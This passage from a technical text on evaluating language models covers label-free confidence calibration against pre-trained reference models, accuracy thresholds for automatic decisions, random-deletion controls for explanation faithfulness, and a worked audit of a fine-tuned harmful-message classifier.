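Two recent methods avoid labels by using the pre-trained model that the chat model was built from. Pre-trained models are often well calibrated, while chat models tend to be overconfident.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, choose a temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities as close as possible to the pre-trained model's. They use only questions on which both models pick the same answer. Suppose the pre-trained model gives option A 0.6 and option B 0.4, and the chat model picks B. The 0.4 says little about how often the chat model is right, since post-training usually improves accuracy. But a temperature fitted to this question would be infinite, because even a confidence of 0.5 in B is higher than 0.4. Including many such questions makes the chat model underconfident.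 (The paper claims that the temperature is infinite for any number of options if the pre-trained model gives the chat model's answer less than an equal share. With three or more options, this isn't always true.)

On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, the method reduced Gemma-3-12B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 23.68% to 8.60%. Temperature scaling with labels did slightly worse, reducing it to 9.75%, perhaps because each subject had few labelled questions. The reference model and the model being calibrated don't need the same architecture. With Gemma as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions fell from 21.23% to 6.99%.

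*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the chat model's answer to the pre-trained model and uses the average probability the pre-trained model assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence score. A version that needs less compute trains a small projection to estimate the pre-trained model's internal state from the chat model's. Across five datasets, BaseCal reduced the ECE by an average of 42.90% compared with the best earlier label-free methods. But the score comes partly from a different model, so it can't measure how confident the chat model itself was.

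Both methods need a pre-trained model that is calibrated on the data in question. Luo and colleagues also assume that a temperature fitted on examples where the models agree works on examples where they disagree. Good calibration on exam questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on refusals or on messages with deleted words, and checking calibration in those cases requires labels. If a fine-tuned model is more accurate than its reference, matching its confidence to the reference's could make it underconfident.

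### Ranks and thresholds

Methods that use only the order of the confidences avoid most of these problems, but temperature can change that order when there are three or more options. For one version of Laya, Brom and Weigang found that one such method of setting thresholds let the system act alone on 180 requests per 1,000 before temperature scaling and 277 after it. For another version, the numbers were nearly the same (882 and 883).

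A developer can set a false-positive rate using only harmless examples, but guaranteeing that 95% of automatic decisions are right requires labels showing which decisions were right. The statistical rule that Brom and Weigang evaluate requires at least 58 labelled decisions above the threshold, and 58 is enough only if all of them are right. A 99% target requires at least 298.

Many developers would pick the lowest threshold that reaches the target on their sample. In 147 of 190 tests, this shortcut missed the target in more than 5% of repeated samples. A stricter procedure called Learn then Test lowers the threshold only while the evidence supports the target. It stayed within the 5% limit in all 190 tests, but it requires people to review more decisions.

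A valid threshold may still fail on new traffic. A threshold that met a 95% accuracy target for Jev's automatic decisions in English met it in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional versions, even though Jev's ECE never exceeded 0.030. In English, 96.2% of the automatic decisions were right, so a drop of more than 1.2 percentage points was enough to miss the target. The threshold therefore needs to be tested in a new setting even if calibration error there is low.

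### Random deletions as a control

The same audit shows why deletion tests need a control. Brom and Weigang deleted words from requests in order of importance and measured the area under the probability curve (smaller is better). They did this for Laya before and after fine-tuning on Portuguese requests:

| Order of deletion | Area before fine-tuning | Area after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Most important words first | 0.490 | 0.631 |
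| Random | 0.675 | 0.790 |
| Difference | 0.185 | 0.159 |

The area for random deletions rose almost as much as the area in the first row, so most of the large apparent drop in faithfulness had little to do with which words the explanation included.

Probabilities may have fallen more slowly because the model became more confident, or because what it relies on really changed. After fine-tuning, Laya answered 42% of the requests correctly from the list of options alone, compared with 18% before. It had apparently learned which kinds of request were common. The random control removes both effects without distinguishing between them.

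Random deletions may also remove the important words. In a ten-word message with two marked words, deleting two words at random removes at least one marked word 38% of the time. Choosing the control words only from the unmarked ones avoids this. The control texts for unlearning tests have the same weakness if they share content with the reasoning step.

### When matching on confidence corrects too much

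Controlling for confidence by comparing only answers with equal confidence can hide a real gain. In the earlier refusal example, doubling all the logits raised the chance of a refusal from 0.90 to 0.988. An evaluator who compares the two models only where they refuse with equal probability will find no improvement, even though users get far fewer dangerous answers.

Matching answers by confidence can also create an apparent difference in faithfulness. Suppose half of the messages are easy and half are hard, and every explanation scores 0.30 for faithfulness on easy messages and 0.10 on hard ones, both before and after fine-tuning. The original model is at least 90% confident only on the easy messages, while the fine-tuned model is that confident on all of them. Among confident answers, the average score is 0.30 for the original model and 0.20 for the fine-tuned one, so faithfulness seems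 to have fallen by a third even though it hasn't changed on any message.

Comparing the same messages in both models avoids this error. The truth-probe control described earlier similarly compared the probe and the model's answer on the same confident claims. Keeping only messages on which both models are equally confident is riskier, because these may be the messages that fine-tuning hardly affected.

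An evaluator might instead estimate how faithfulness varies with confidence and subtract the effect. This assumes the relationship is the same across the models being compared, which Brom and Weigang's results give reason to doubt. For Laya on Portuguese requests, the rank correlation between confidence and the deletion area was −0.38 before fine-tuning and +0.25 after it. More confident answers therefore tended to have better explanations in the original model and worse ones in the fine-tuned model. An adjustment estimated on the original model would move the fine-tuned model's scores in the wrong direction.

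Requests with nearly the same confidence can have very different explanations, and a confidence adjustment would treat them almost identically. Laya was 99.7% confident that one request was about converting times, and deleting a single word removed almost all of that probability. It was 99.99% confident about a calendar request, but no single deletion changed its decision because several words carried the same information.

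Part of the reversal may come from measuring the area with probabilities, which hardly change when a model is very confident. With log-odds and a different explanation method, more confident answers had slightly better explanations in all four Laya tests. But the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.25, too weak to predict which explanations are faithful.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a classifier that labels messages harmful or harmless. Its comprehensiveness, the drop in probability after deleting the words an explanation marks as important, rises from 0.20 to 0.26. The developer announces that the classifier's explanations have become more faithful.

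Before calculating anything else, the evaluator decides on the smallest gain that would matter, say 0.02, and saves both models' logits for full and shortened messages. They then compare the models message by message and repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds. If the score varies between 0.19 and 0.27 from seed to seed, the gain may be due to chance.

If the gain holds up, the next measurements are these. For simplicity, suppose every message behaves like the average one. The last two columns give the results to expect if the gain is spurious or real:

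| Measurement | Original model | Fine-tuned, spurious gain | Fine-tuned, real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Confidence on full messages | 0.993 | 0.971 | 0.993 |
| Margin on full messages | 5.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Margin without the marked words | 1.34 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Original model's score at matched confidence | | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Share of the margin lost without the marked words | 73% | 74% | 80% |
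| Share lost without random unmarked words | 30% | 30% | 30% |

**Confidence.** In the spurious case, fine-tuning has lowered confidence on full messages from 0.993 to 0.971. In the real case, confidence is the same.

**Rescaling.** Dividing the original model's logits by 1.43 lowers its confidence to 0.971. If its score rises to 0.25, lower confidence can explain 0.05 of the 0.06 gain. In the real case, confidence does not differ, so the whole gain remains. The evaluator then reruns the explanation method on the rescaled probabilities and repeats the comparison.

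A shared temperature cancels out when the evaluator divides the drop in the log-odds margin by the original margin. This share barely changes in the spurious case, but it rises from 73% to 80% in the real case, so there the label depends more on the marked words. For real data, the evaluator should divide the average drop by the average margin, because single messages with margins near zero produce extreme ratios.

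**Random words.** The random share is 30% in every column. If fine-tuning had raised it to 40%, the model would have become more sensitive to missing words in general, a change that no shared temperature can correct. The evaluator should compare shares rather than drops in probability. In the spurious case, the probability drop for random words rises from 0.02 to 0.05, and subtracting that drop from the main score still leaves a false gain of 0.03.

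**Attainable limits.** If the share for marked words has risen, the evaluator applies the min-max normalisation to each model's log-odds. The rise may mean only that the model now depends on fewer words. If so, the model has really changed, but the developer's claim about its explanations is still wrong.

The evaluator can get evidence that doesn't depend on probabilities by training both models to treat an invented word as decisive, then counting how often the explanation ranks that word first. Even this test isn't certain. When Brom and Weigang planted such a word, the model learned the rule, but its log-odds showed the expected pattern in only 35 to 38% of the test messages.

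In the spurious case, 0.01 of the gain remains after rescaling. Suppose its 90% confidence interval runs from −0.005 to 0.023. The interval includes zero, so the evaluator hasn't detected a gain. But Brom and Weigang warn against treating such a result as proof that two methods are equivalent. To show equivalence, the whole interval would have to lie between −0.02 and 0.02.

The evaluator should report the two original scores, confidence on full and shortened messages, the temperature, the matched score with its interval, the results for random words and the number of fine-tuning runs. In this case, the evaluator could conclude that lower confidence can explain most of the gain, and that a remaining gain of up to 0.023 is possible. In the real case, the evaluator could say that the label now depends more on the marked words and that a confidence shift doesn't explain the gain. To say that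 the explanations improved, the evaluator would also need a higher score relative to the attainable limits.

### Models that don't reveal their probabilities

Many commercial models return only text. Asking such a model how confident it is may not help, since Müller and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models mostly state a few high values, whether or not the answer is right. With 12 models, they also sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of matching answers as confidence. Of the four methods they compared, only this one was well calibrated.

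It can still fail if a model makes the same mistake every time, if a question has several valid answers, or if the evaluator wrongly groups different answers together. Müller and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice and numerical questions, whose answers are easier to group than open-ended ones.

In the invented audit, sampling ten labels for each of 1,000 shortened messages would give the messages' average probability with a standard error of about 0.004, precise enough to detect a gain of 0.06. But it wouldn't give useful log-odds for single messages. At a probability of 0.993, all ten labels agree more than 93% of the time, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite.

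If the API lets users set the decoding temperature, the evaluator can still run the rescaling test by sampling the original model at T = 1.43. This method is exact only if the label is a single token and the system doesn't discard unlikely tokens.

Evaluators can also sample across different wordings of a prompt. Cox and colleagues found that spreading samples over paraphrases of a question predicted wrong answers better than drawing the same number from one wording. They measured this with AUROC, so the result concerns ranking, not whether probabilities match frequencies. Their method also separates variation between paraphrases from variation within each one. If fine-tuning mainly reduces the variation between paraphrases, the model has become less sensitive to wording, which an evaluator could otherwise mistake for higher confidence.

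Some APIs return probabilities but round them. Jev rounds to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers have a probability of exactly 1.00. The true probability could be anything from 0.995 up, so the log-odds are at least 5.3 but have no upper limit, and temperature scaling cannot correct them. When Brom and Weigang deleted single words or short phrases, the probability was 1.00 both before and after the deletion in 58 to 67% of cases, so the effect of those deletions is unknown. For many of the other deletions, they could still put a lower or upper limit on the effect. For 60 to 70% of Jev's decisions, at least one deletion certainly reduced the log-odds.
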